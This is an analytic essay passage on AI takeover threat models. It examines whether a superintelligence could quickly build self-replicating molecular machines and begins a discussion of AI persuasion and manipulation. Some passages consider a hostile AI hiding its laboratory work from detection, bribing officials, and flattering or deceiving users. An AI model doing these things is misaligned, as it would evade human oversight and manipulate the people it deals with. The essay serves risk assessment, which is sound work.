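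Algae are complete self-copying systems that contain ribosomes. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes them as solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, many of which double in number every ten to twenty hours. One recently developed strain takes just over two hours. Cells also contain rotary motors and a protein called kinesin, which carries cargo along a track at up to 200 steps per second.

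These examples show that physics permits microscopic machines that follow instructions, run on sunlight and make more of themselves. They do not show that such machines could work without water or build themselves from diamond.

### Why evolution misses many designs

Much better machines may be possible even though evolution has not found them in several billion years. The usual explanation is that natural selection can only favour changes that help immediately. A giraffe's laryngeal nerve runs from the brain down the neck, around the aorta and back up to the throat, a route that made sense in its fish ancestors. Rerouting it would require several genetic changes at once, and each would be useless alone.

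This restriction is severe. If a mutation gives a reproductive advantage s in a population of size N, its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, the mutation has only a 6% chance of spreading that far, which would take about 768 generations. Combinations of genes are even harder to select for. If five genes are useful only together, and each is present in a tenth of the population, one individual in 100,000 will have all five.

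*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* argues that evolution would be unlikely to produce a molecular arm that can place atoms, even if an engineer could build one easily, because the arm is useless until it is complete. Similarly, freely rotating wheels are among the simplest human inventions, but they seem to have evolved only three times, always at the molecular scale.

This explains how a good design could remain undiscovered, but it doesn't help identify one. Evolution has also done very well with the kinds of designs it can reach. Some bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, about as long as the factory in *Nanosystems* would take to make its own mass. Any advantage of artificial machines would probably be less in speed than in strength and the range of things they could consume or make.

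### Strong bonds and weak forces

The argument for greater strength starts from the forces between atoms. Breaking a covalent bond, in which two atoms share electrons, takes roughly 500 zeptojoules when both atoms are carbon (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules). The forces that fold a protein into its working shape are at least ten times weaker, and often a hundred times or more. Heat at room temperature supplies about 4 zeptojoules per atom, so it almost never breaks a carbon–carbon bond but can easily break one of the weakest contacts in a protein. The protein keeps its shape because many contacts act together.

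This weakness made proteins easier to evolve, because a small mutation in a loosely folded protein often yields a slightly different protein that still works. In diamond, every carbon atom has four strong bonds in a rigid lattice, so a small change is much less likely to produce anything useful. Engineers do not have to rely on random changes, so they could use the stronger material.

Yudkowsky has summarised this by saying that "static cling" holds living things together. A critic who simulates crystals for a living objected that this was false, because a protein's backbone is a covalent chain and a protein that unfolds when heated often refolds as it cools. Yudkowsky replied that the fuller picture was interesting chemistry but did not affect his point, since micron-sized machines with covalent shells could still tear through cell membranes and evolution would still have trouble reaching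 such designs. The critic agreed that diamond is stronger than protein but doubted that the machines would work, because enzymes need to be flexible to do chemistry.

Yudkowsky's phrase is misleading about proteins, but a real difference in strength remains after correcting it. The critic's point about flexibility matters more. A hard shell might well protect a microscopic machine, but a self-copying machine must also carry out hundreds of chemical steps, and the strength of rigid parts is not evidence that they could do this.

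### The designs in *Nanosystems*

Drexler tried to answer that question with calculations for individual components. One is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, compared with roughly 10,000 in a haemoglobin molecule and over 100,000 in a ribosome. Another is a robot arm that could place molecules with atomic precision. Drexler's sketch of the arm had millions of atoms, but *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* reports that a later atom-by-atom design for a similar machine needed only 2,596. In the letters that Baum introduced, Drexler claimed that well-chosen reactions could run at a million steps per second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

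His approach inspired others. In 1998 Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, designed an artificial red blood cell, essentially a microscopic diamond tank of compressed oxygen. He calculated that the tank would withstand 100,000 atmospheres and that, if filled to only 1,000, it would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. According to the essay, this exact design could plausibly fail, but its failure would not put every alternative out of reach.

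That argument is reasonable for artificial blood cells, because strong tanks and compressed gas are well understood, but it is weaker for a self-copying machine. An oxygen tank has one main job, and a large safety margin in pressure can absorb mistakes elsewhere. A replicator has to gather and refine materials, obtain power, and build and assemble all its own parts, and a wide margin in one task does not make up for failure in another.

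### How fast copying could go

Suppose such a machine exists, has a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kg, and copies itself once an hour. After n hours the total mass is 10⁻¹⁵ × 2ⁿ kg. To reach 10¹⁵ kg, roughly the mass of the carbon in all living things, the population must grow by a factor of 10³⁰. That takes log₂(10³⁰) ≈ 100 doublings, or just over four days.

| Hours | Total mass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ kg |
| 50 | About 1 kg |
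| 60 | About 1 tonne |
| 80 | About 1 million tonnes |
| 100 | About 1 trillion tonnes |

After two days the whole population weighs about as much as a bag of sugar, and two days later it outweighs all the world's forests. A bacterium also has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁵ kg and can double three times as fast, so by the same calculation bacteria would outweigh the forests in 33 hours. This has never happened because bacteria run out of food and suitable places to live. Exponential growth reaches its limits quickly, so the physical question is what those limits are.

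The main study of self-replicating machines that consume living matter is *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment, a scenario better known as "grey goo". Freitas estimated that the simplest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and two of Drexler's arms, each placing a million atoms per second. At that rate the arms would need 35 seconds to build a copy, but he allowed 100. With unlimited food and no other constraint, such machines would convert the living world in about two hours.

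**Heat.** Freitas found heat to be the tightest constraint. Machines of the kind Drexler described would give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built. In the hourly example, the last doubling would release about 80 times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in that hour. The planet can shed extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more. If the last doubling releases energy E, and the average surface temperature may not exceed T, that doubling must take at least

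t = E ÷ (4πR²εσT⁴ − S),

where R is the Earth's radius, ε is how well its surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and S is the absorbed sunlight. Selected results from Freitas show how much depends on the machines' efficiency.

| Warming allowed | Shortest last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Shortest last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
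| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas estimated that ecophagy would take about 20 months if it warmed the world by only 4°C, roughly the level he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately. But his own formula gives 20 months for the last doubling alone. Once heat limits growth, the earlier doublings together take about as long again, so the total is around three years. The right-hand column depends on Drexler's suggestion that nearly reversible chemistry might waste a thousand times less energy. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and noted that plants use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

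Existing designs for self-copying molecular machines contain up to 8% sulphur by weight, while living matter contains about 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a better choice of ingredients might avoid the problem. Freitas also thought that chemical energy might run out before carbon, because diamond-like products store more energy than the living matter they are made from.

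Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would need nearly a month to spread around the world. Releasing them from many places would shorten the time, but something would first have to carry them there.

Freitas also considered replicators that float in the air, taking carbon from carbon dioxide and energy from the Sun. If they were already spread evenly around the world, they could block out the sunlight in about two days. By then they would have used only 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere. Because they would be shading one another, their growth would stop being exponential, and using up the rest would take another 72 days.

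*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* cites this study for the claim that such machines could black out the sky in under three days while consuming the whole biosphere. This combines two separate scenarios, since the airborne machines consume the atmosphere and the slower, heat-limited ones consume living things.

A footnote to the essay contains a better criticism. Freitas treated his result as the fastest possible rate, but he took from *Nanosystems* the assumption that a single radiation hit would disable a machine. Drexler made that assumption to be cautious, because it made his own task harder. In a worst-case study, it understates the danger because it requires replicators to carry heavy shielding. Freitas's smallest long-lived airborne machine has a radius of 275 nanometres, of which only the inner 59 contain working machinery, so about 99% of its volume is shielding. Since copying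 time in his model is proportional to radius, removing the shielding would make copying almost five times as fast.

The footnote concludes that Freitas's figure is neither a clear upper bound nor a clear lower one, and suggests that the true limit for consuming the biosphere from a single replicator might be three hours or thirty days, but is almost surely not three years. The criticism of the shielding is correct, but it does not affect the heat limit, which alone can produce a figure of three years if the machines are wasteful and the warming has to stay small. Three hours is hard to believe because, to reach the far side of the world in that time, the machines would have to travel at about 1,850 metres per second, nearly twice the highest speed Freitas considered even for replicators that join together into larger craft.

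Freitas thought replicators of this sort were very unlikely to arise by accident, and found that careful monitoring would detect every scenario he considered early enough for a response. But the response he had in mind was a fleet of defensive nanorobots, built in advance with technology as good as the attacker's. If a superintelligence had this technology before anyone else, people would have the warning but no such fleet to respond with.

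### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

The best-known dispute over whether any of these machines could exist took place between 2001 and 2003. Smalley, who had won his Nobel Prize for helping to discover fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), opened it with an article in *Scientific American*. He argued that a molecular assembler would need many "fingers" to control every atom around the site of a reaction, and that these fingers, being made of atoms too, would be too fat to fit in the available space.

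Drexler and several colleagues answered that many reactions involve only two molecules. The machine can fix one in place and hold the other on a single tool, while the bonds within each molecule hold its atoms together. They argued that the problem cannot be fundamental, because the ribosome builds precise structures without a separate finger to control each atom.

Smalley also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would stay stuck to the tool instead of coming off at the right spot. Drexler's group accepted that this would happen in some reactions but denied that it would happen in all. Baum shows one of Drexler's proposed solutions, in which a tool inserts a small carbon group into a strained bond on the workpiece, twists by 90 degrees to break part of its hold on the group, and then pulls away to break the rest.

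In 2003 Smalley changed his approach. He agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but said that these work only in water, so a machine that depended on them could never make anything unstable in water. That would rule out silicon crystals, steel and most other materials of modern technology. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes, and how it would detect and replace damaged ones.

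Drexler replied that his factories contained no enzymes. Conveyors and positioners would do the work that water and random motion do in a cell, and nearby chemical groups could imitate the helpful effects of a solvent. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without living cells, and he proposed to add control over position. He treated faults and repairs as systems engineering problems that computers, safety margins and spare parts could solve.

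In his last letter, Smalley compared chemistry to love, which nobody can produce by pushing two people together. He argued that molecules have to follow a particular path through a many-dimensional space, and that a simple push will usually cause the wrong reaction. He expected the reactions that a mechanical arm could perform reliably to make up "a very, very short list". He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots, while Drexler thought false reassurance was the greater danger.

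The magazine ended the exchange there. Drexler returned to it in a June 2004 letter, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. He wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

Smalley's arguments fail as proofs of impossibility. The ribosome is a counterexample to his argument about fingers, and chemists do a great deal of controlled synthesis without water. But these examples show only that some reactions work, so they don't refute his remark that the list of workable reactions would be short. Drexler needed a set of reactions large enough to build every part of the machine, including the tools that carry out the reactions. He offered calculations for some of them but could not point to an experiment for the whole set.

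### Later objections from chemistry

Critics have since made the same point in more detail. At very small scales, surfaces attract each other strongly, so the parts of a dry machine would tend to stick together. Researchers have run computer simulations of tools that place carbon atoms on diamond, but these tools need a high vacuum because the chemical groups they carry react with almost anything. A microscopic machine would have to maintain that vacuum while taking in material and expelling waste.

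Supplying energy is another difficulty. To drive a reaction that would not happen by itself, a cell couples it to one that would, and its enzymes do this by changing shape. Flexible parts shake violently at room temperature, so it is hard for a rigid arm to use them to place anything accurately. If the machine needs enzymes to make its fuel and ingredients, it also needs ribosomes to make the enzymes, and the mechanical arms become a burdensome addition to an ordinary cell.

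One reply is that these objections depend on changing one feature of the cell at a time and leaving everything else as it is. For example, electricity or moving rods could carry power through a sealed wall without any enzymes. Another reply is that a system could use living cells for bulk growth and dry machinery only for products that cells cannot make.

The objections are most serious for a tiny replicator operating in the open, which has to carry out every step itself in dirty surroundings. They are much weaker against a factory, which can be large enough for pumps, purified ingredients and a vacuum chamber. Grey goo, the scenario in which replicators consume the biosphere, is therefore the least secure part of the case. A factory would not do that, but one that could make better computers, weapons and further factories might still give its owner a great deal of power.

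### The 2006 review

Drexler had repeatedly asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 the United States produced something close to one. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its report *A Matter of Size*, began with structures that form by themselves when their parts meet in the right conditions. The committee found this feasible for materials and simple devices, but saw a difficulty with complicated ones, because simple self-assembly has no way of correcting errors. If each of n steps fails with probability p, the proportion of products with no errors is

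(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

Freitas's replicator would contain 70 million atoms. With an error rate of one in a million atoms, practically no copies would be perfect, while at one in a hundred million, about half would be. A workable machine would therefore need extraordinary accuracy, a way of correcting mistakes, or a design that tolerates them. Cells and ordinary factories correct mistakes, so the difficulty does not rule out complicated machines.

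The committee then considered molecular manufacturing itself. It described experiments in which scientists used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and others in which they placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon. It saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at the atomic scale, but it saw a "vast gulf" between these slow experiments and mass production. To make large objects cheaply, the proposed machines would have to make very few errors, work very fast and waste almost no energy.

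The National Academies committee concluded that theorists could calculate the performance of molecular manufacturing systems, but that nobody could yet predict it with confidence. The range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency remained uncertain, as did the best route for research. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Even *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, a summary from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reported the committee's finding that the reliability of such systems is very difficult to predict.

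No known law of physics forbids programmable machines that build with molecular precision and copy themselves, and every living cell is an example. Experiments have shown that mechanical positioning can control at least a few reactions. But nobody has produced a design for a self-copying machine made of stronger materials than cells are that is complete enough for other scientists to check, including its power supply, ingredients, error correction and order of assembly. We don't yet know whether any such design would work. Premise 1 can rely on what biology already does, and on the good reasons to think that evolution left much undiscovered, but not yet on the performance figures in *Nanosystems*.

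## How quickly a superintelligence could build such machines

A machine that physics allows may still take decades to build. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites him as evidence that exploratory engineering can work. The delay also matters, because molecular manufacturing would give a superintelligence power over people only if it could develop the technology before they could respond.

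Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could build such machines quickly. He expects it to begin by designing proteins, which existing biotechnology can make, and to use them as the first in a series of tools that ends with much stronger machines. His critics think each stage would require long experimental work, however clever the designer.

### How much of the work is thinking

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes the task as mostly a matter of thought, and its best guess is that the testing would not take very long. It also claims that a superintelligence running on existing computers could think at least 10,000 times as fast as people do.

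Yudkowsky defends this view with the history of protein folding. Biologists tried for decades to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. He recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not do it. He himself considered it the least likely step in his scenario, and claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins chosen because they fold predictably. Then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near superintelligent, learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins in general. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who now dismisses the design of molecular machines as too complicated would have dismissed AlphaFold for the same reason.

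This is a good answer to the claim that molecular behaviour is too complicated to predict. It also shows that prediction can avoid a hard calculation, since AlphaFold does not simulate the folding. But AlphaFold learned from a public database of experimentally determined protein structures, which laboratories had been adding to since the 1970s. There is no comparable record of how artificial molecular machines behave.

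Others in the same discussion pointed out that AlphaFold still makes mistakes, and that predicting one protein's shape is easier than predicting how a large number of molecules will work together. Prediction errors also accumulate, as assembly errors do, so a design with 100 new parts, each 99% likely to work as predicted, would have only a 37% chance of working on the first attempt. These critics accepted that better prediction would reduce the number of experiments, but doubted that it could reduce them to one. The book's supplement also predicts some testing, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much would be necessary.

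### What happened when people tried

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist who ran the chess experiment described earlier, investigated the Nanofactory Collaboration, the most serious attempt to build a molecular factory from diamond-like materials. Freitas and Ralph Merkle founded it in 2000. They planned to show that mechanosynthesis works on diamond, then build complex structures with it, then run many such operations in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to complete the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

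Nearly everyone in the project worked on theory. One typical paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. There is no useful friction at this scale, so the tool has to bond chemically with its cargo and then break the bond at the right moment. Titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and then tearing it away.

The calculations showed that the carbon pair would readily bond to the diamond. But when the tool withdrew, pulling the pair off the surface again took less energy than leaving it there. In simulations, placement failed four times out of five with a tool containing germanium and every time with a silicon version. The tools also tended to fuse or pick up stray hydrogen if they came too close together.

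A later paper from the same research programme used a more detailed simulation and found that the germanium tool worked reliably. Titotal doubted this, since it meant that the higher-energy outcome would always occur. A reader suggested that the earlier calculation might have left out the energy of the atoms' vibrations, which could change which outcome had more energy. Physicists could disagree about the answer, and only an experiment could settle it.

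The collaboration had one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had publicly criticised Drexler's proposals but thought they deserved a test. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. As far as titotal could find, only one group had imaged the necessary surface, and without an image nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team turned to silicon, where it used a microscope tip to flip pairs of atoms back and forth. It had not learned of the imaging problem from the theorists' work on tools for diamond.

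Titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, molecular factories were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all. This guess reflects informed pessimism about human research. It provides little evidence about the most capable systems Yudkowsky has in mind, because titotal considered AI only over roughly the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion. Titotal's account is more useful for showing where the time went. Researchers spent some of it on calculations that a better mind might have got right the first time, and some on learning a fact about diamond surfaces that they could discover only in the laboratory.

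### Carbon atoms in place

The first stage of the plan has since made progress, though on silicon instead of diamond. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has published a series of preprints with Freitas and Merkle as co-authors.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the small electric current that crosses the gap. It is hard to know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) introduced a microscope that reverses this arrangement. Tall molecules stand on a flat surface, and a silicon chip with a flat top takes the place of the tip. Each molecule acts as a probe that images the chip and can then be used to change it.

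Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this microscope to place carbon. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip with voltage pulses, which left two silicon atoms ready to react. Then they removed a protective iodine atom from one of the tall molecules, exposing a pair of carbon atoms at its end. They lined the molecule up with the target, switched off the voltage and brought the two together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. When they drew the molecule back, the carbon pair stayed on the chip. Each molecule delivers only one pair, so the team used a new molecule for each placement.

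The placement succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X and attached further pairs to carbon that was already in place, making chains of four atoms. One sequence of four steps produced two such chains side by side. The success rates of the steps were 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, and multiplying them gives a chance of about 70% that all four succeed without a retry.

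All this took place in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero. Building a working machine would also require far greater reliability. Drexler's planetary gear has about 3,500 atoms, so building something of that size two atoms at a time would take about 1,750 placements. If each placement had a 93% chance of success and mistakes couldn't be corrected, the chance of completing it would be less than one in 10⁵⁰. For an even chance, each placement would have to succeed about 99.96% of the time.

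The experiments also provide evidence about how far calculation can replace testing. When the molecule withdraws, either the germanium-carbon bond or the silicon-carbon bond can break. Cowie and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively. On these figures, the silicon bond should break slightly more easily and the placement should usually fail, but in practice the germanium bond usually broke. The two figures differ by about 1%, which is probably less than the error in the calculation, so the team could not have predicted its success rate from them.

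Calculation was a much better guide in a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. With results this uneven, they could aim for a particular structure only if it took about five steps or fewer. They reasoned that a tool with carbon in place of the germanium would hold its end more tightly and so be more likely to remove silicon. They built one, also with shorter legs, and it removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at a warmer 77 degrees above absolute zero. The new tool was far more reliable, though 163 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

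A better mind would presumably find more changes of that kind, and sooner. The researchers also achieved a simple form of error correction by removing a silicon atom that an earlier step had left out of place. But the work needed custom microscopes, specially made molecules and many hundreds of trials. The first controlled placement of carbon by this method came about 26 years after the collaboration was founded.

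### What faster thinking saves

Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction p of a project, and that a faster mind does this part s times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up 70% of a project's time and becomes 10,000 times as fast, the whole project goes only 3.3 times as fast, because the other 30% takes as long as before. Thinking ten times as fast already makes the project go 2.7 times as fast, so an extremely fast mind would finish it only a little sooner than a fairly fast one.

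The formula treats the experimental part as fixed, and a superintelligence would try to shrink that too. If it makes the experiments e times as quick overall, the speed-up becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p)/e + p/s).

The table applies this to a project that would take people sixty years, assuming a superintelligence thinks 10,000 times as fast as they do. The sixty-year figure comes from titotal's guess and serves only as an illustration.

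| Share of the project that is thinking | Experiments as slow as before | Experiments 10 times as quick | Experiments 100 times as quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years | 16 weeks |
| 70% | 18 years | 22 months | 10 weeks |
| 90% | 6 years | 7 months | 24 days |
| 99% | 7 months | 24 days | 4 days |

This table includes the forecasts of both sides of the dispute. Someone who believes the work is 99% thinking will expect it to take months at most, even if experiments get no faster, but someone who believes it is half thinking will expect decades unless the laboratory work speeds up too. In most rows, making experiments ten times as fast saves more time than any further increase in the speed of thought.

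A superintelligence could save experimental time by choosing better experiments, learning more from each one, and running many at once. A project that needs 1,000 week-long experiments would take about 19 years if they were run one after another. Twenty laboratories could finish in fifty weeks if the experiments could be run twenty at a time. If better predictions also made nine-tenths of the experiments unnecessary, and the rest could still be run twenty at a time, the work would take five weeks. Extra laboratories don't help, however, when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

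Some of the "thinking" may not speed up either. Accurate simulations of molecules can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and a faster mind would still have to wait for them. With the most common method, doubling the number of atoms typically takes about eight times as much computation. The system might find a shortcut, as AlphaFold did for protein folding, but some calculations may not have one. Waiting a few weeks for a simulation would seriously delay a takeover meant to take days, but it would matter little if the system were patient and could keep its project hidden for years.

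### Limits on what intelligence can speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, takes an economic approach to the same question. He points out that an air force with no spare planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots, and suggests asking how much each task would gain from more intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, running at ten to a hundred times human speed, and lists five things that would still limit them. The last column of the table below applies his list to molecular machines.

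| Limit | Amodei's example | For molecular machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Somebody has to make the tool molecules, prepare the surfaces and repair the equipment |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the results to choose between their theories | Few reactions of this kind have ever had a test |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Many small parts shake and stick together in ways that are hard to foresee |
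| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements | A hostile system could ignore the law but would have to avoid attention |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Reactions release heat, and bonds have a fixed strength |

Amodei expects the limits on a superintelligence to be tight at first and then to loosen as the systems invent ways around all of them except physical laws. For example, they might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals. He rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would make little difference.

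He estimates that the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise tenfold or more. He argues that a small number of people make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

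This reasoning partly supports Yudkowsky's side, since it suggests that a shortage of good ideas often limits progress. But Amodei also relies on most of the discoveries being independent, so that his systems can pursue many at once. Molecular manufacturing seems less suited to this approach, because each generation of tools is needed to build the next.

A system working against people would also face different limits. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect laws and avoid harming anyone. A hostile one would not need to wait for regulatory approval, but it would have to obtain equipment, materials and perhaps human staff without arousing suspicion. Running twenty laboratories at once would save time but make detection more likely. Titotal thought that people would have a very good chance of detecting such a project if they looked for it.

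### The route through proteins

In 1981, Drexler first proposed starting with proteins, because cells already make them. A designer who could specify a protein with the right shape would get a precise molecular part without needing a molecular factory. The difficulty was finding a sequence of amino acids that would fold into that shape. Drexler (2024) writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that, after forty disappointing years, AI has removed this obstacle. AlphaFold predicts the shape a given sequence will take. Newer programs, called diffusion models, work in the other direction, refining a random arrangement step by step into a new protein.

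A protein of the right shape is still far from a factory. Drexler says a long chain of developments remains, from systems made of many proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the slow part and AI to determine the speed of progress, a view closer to Yudkowsky's than to titotal's. But he also thinks the technology matters less than it might seem, because advances in robotics and automated research would bring broadly similar increases in people's ability to build things.

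Titotal also questioned the transition from proteins to stronger materials. A protein machine is flexible and works in water, so it may not hold a reactive tool more steadily than a computer-controlled microscope does. The supplement answers that proteins already help to make bone and wood, so they can handle materials other than themselves. That is true, but bone and wood form in water at body temperature, while the carbon placements in Ottawa needed a vacuum and extreme cold. Nobody has yet shown how to get from one set of conditions to the other.

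It can also be hard to separate an AI system's contribution from the laboratory work behind it. Suppose a system helped identify a new enzyme using results that a laboratory had spent years collecting. This would be poor evidence that AI can do without experiments, but it could still be an example of AI making good use of existing results.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI complains that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch finds it plausible that AI systems could improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but it is less sure that a shortage of clever workers is the main obstacle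 to nanotechnology.

It proposes choosing one technology and defining it exactly, stating what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would need. The only public example it identifies is Damon Binder's study of energy production after human-level AI. Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

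Nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like, so Epoch AI suggests modelling a billion systems that are each as good as the best human experts. If these systems could develop molecular manufacturing in a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too. If they could not, a superintelligence might still succeed, but the exercise would at least identify the ability that the expert-level systems lacked and a superintelligence would need.

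A very rough first estimate for mechanosynthesis shows that the difficulty is placing many atoms quickly enough. If placing one pair of atoms and checking the result took ten minutes, and every placement succeeded, a single microscope could build the 2,596-atom robot arm described earlier in about nine days. Freitas's replicator, with its 70 million atoms, would take the same microscope more than 660 years, or a little over a year at one placement per second.

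A system that started with today's instruments would have to make small, fast, reliable arms and use them to make more before it could build a replicator atom by atom. The time this takes depends mainly on how many rounds of building, testing and redesign come before the first good arm, and nobody has a sound estimate of that number. At a week per round, a few dozen rounds would take less than a year, and a thousand would take about two decades. Until someone narrows that range, people who design safeguards cannot assume that development would be slow. The claim that a superintelligence would have such machines within days or weeks also has no experimental support.

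## Manipulation of people

An AI system that could not yet build anything might still get people to act for it. It would only need a way to communicate with them, and some of the people who already talk to chatbots control money, weapons or the computers that run AI systems. The power this would give a superintelligence depends on how strongly communication can influence people, and on whether the system would need to influence millions or only a few.

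### Kinds of influence

Researchers who measure *persuasion* usually count any change in beliefs or actions that communication causes, whether or not the means are fair. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, usually covertly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses "persuasion" more narrowly, for influence that people know about and accept, and uses "coercion" for influence that they know about but do not accept.

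*Coercion* removes every acceptable choice but one. It leaves judgement intact; a robber's victim, for example, reasons well in handing over the wallet. *Deception* means intentionally giving someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, because one can also manipulate people without giving them any false belief, for example by making them angry just before they decide.

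These definitions were made for people, and it is not obvious how to apply them to a machine. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking at four things.

- **Incentives.** Draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to everything they affect, and from there to its reward in training. If a path from action to reward runs through somebody's beliefs or moods, the system has an incentive to change them. It may never learn to act on that incentive.
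- **Intent.** A system intends an effect, in their sense, if its behaviour makes sense as a plan to produce that effect. This does not require consciousness. One sign is that the system changes its methods when the old ones stop working.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** One test is whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted. It is hard to apply, because people change their minds anyway and disagree about which changes are bad.

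Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they do not offer a final definition. Covertness is a matter of degree, since someone may know that a chatbot is trying to change their mind without knowing how it chose its words.

### A selective argument, a flatterer and a bribe

Suppose you want to stop a friend from boarding a plane, so you tell them about several recent crashes, all of which really happened. If you meant your friend to overestimate the danger, you deceived them without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues use this example to show that a true statement can mislead. A barrister also leaves out whatever would help the other side, but few people would call that manipulation, because the court knows what barristers do and hears from both sides. A selective argument becomes manipulative when the listener does not know it is selective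 or has no way to correct for it. David Rand, a senior author of two of the studies described below, warned that accurate claims from chatbots "can still mislead by omission", as AIhub reported.

A flattering companion is harder to classify. A chatbot might tell a lonely user that all his ideas are brilliant. He knows that it is a program and enjoys the praise, but he probably does not know that it would have praised the opposite ideas just as warmly. The chatbot may have no plan, if it has simply learned from ratings that users like praise. If he leaves his job because of that praise, and would not have done so had he known how little it meant, it still seems fair to say that the chatbot manipulated him.

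A bribe is neither manipulation nor coercion under these definitions. An official who sells a password knows what is going on, and the offer adds a choice instead of removing one. The harm falls on the people who trusted the official. A safety test for manipulation alone would miss a system that achieved its goals by paying people. If the system later threatened to reveal the bribe unless the official did more, that would be coercion.

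### How far a chatbot can move opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as

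effect = average final rating after a persuasive conversation − average final rating in the control group.

The leading commercial models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The experiments also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

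| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with one just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
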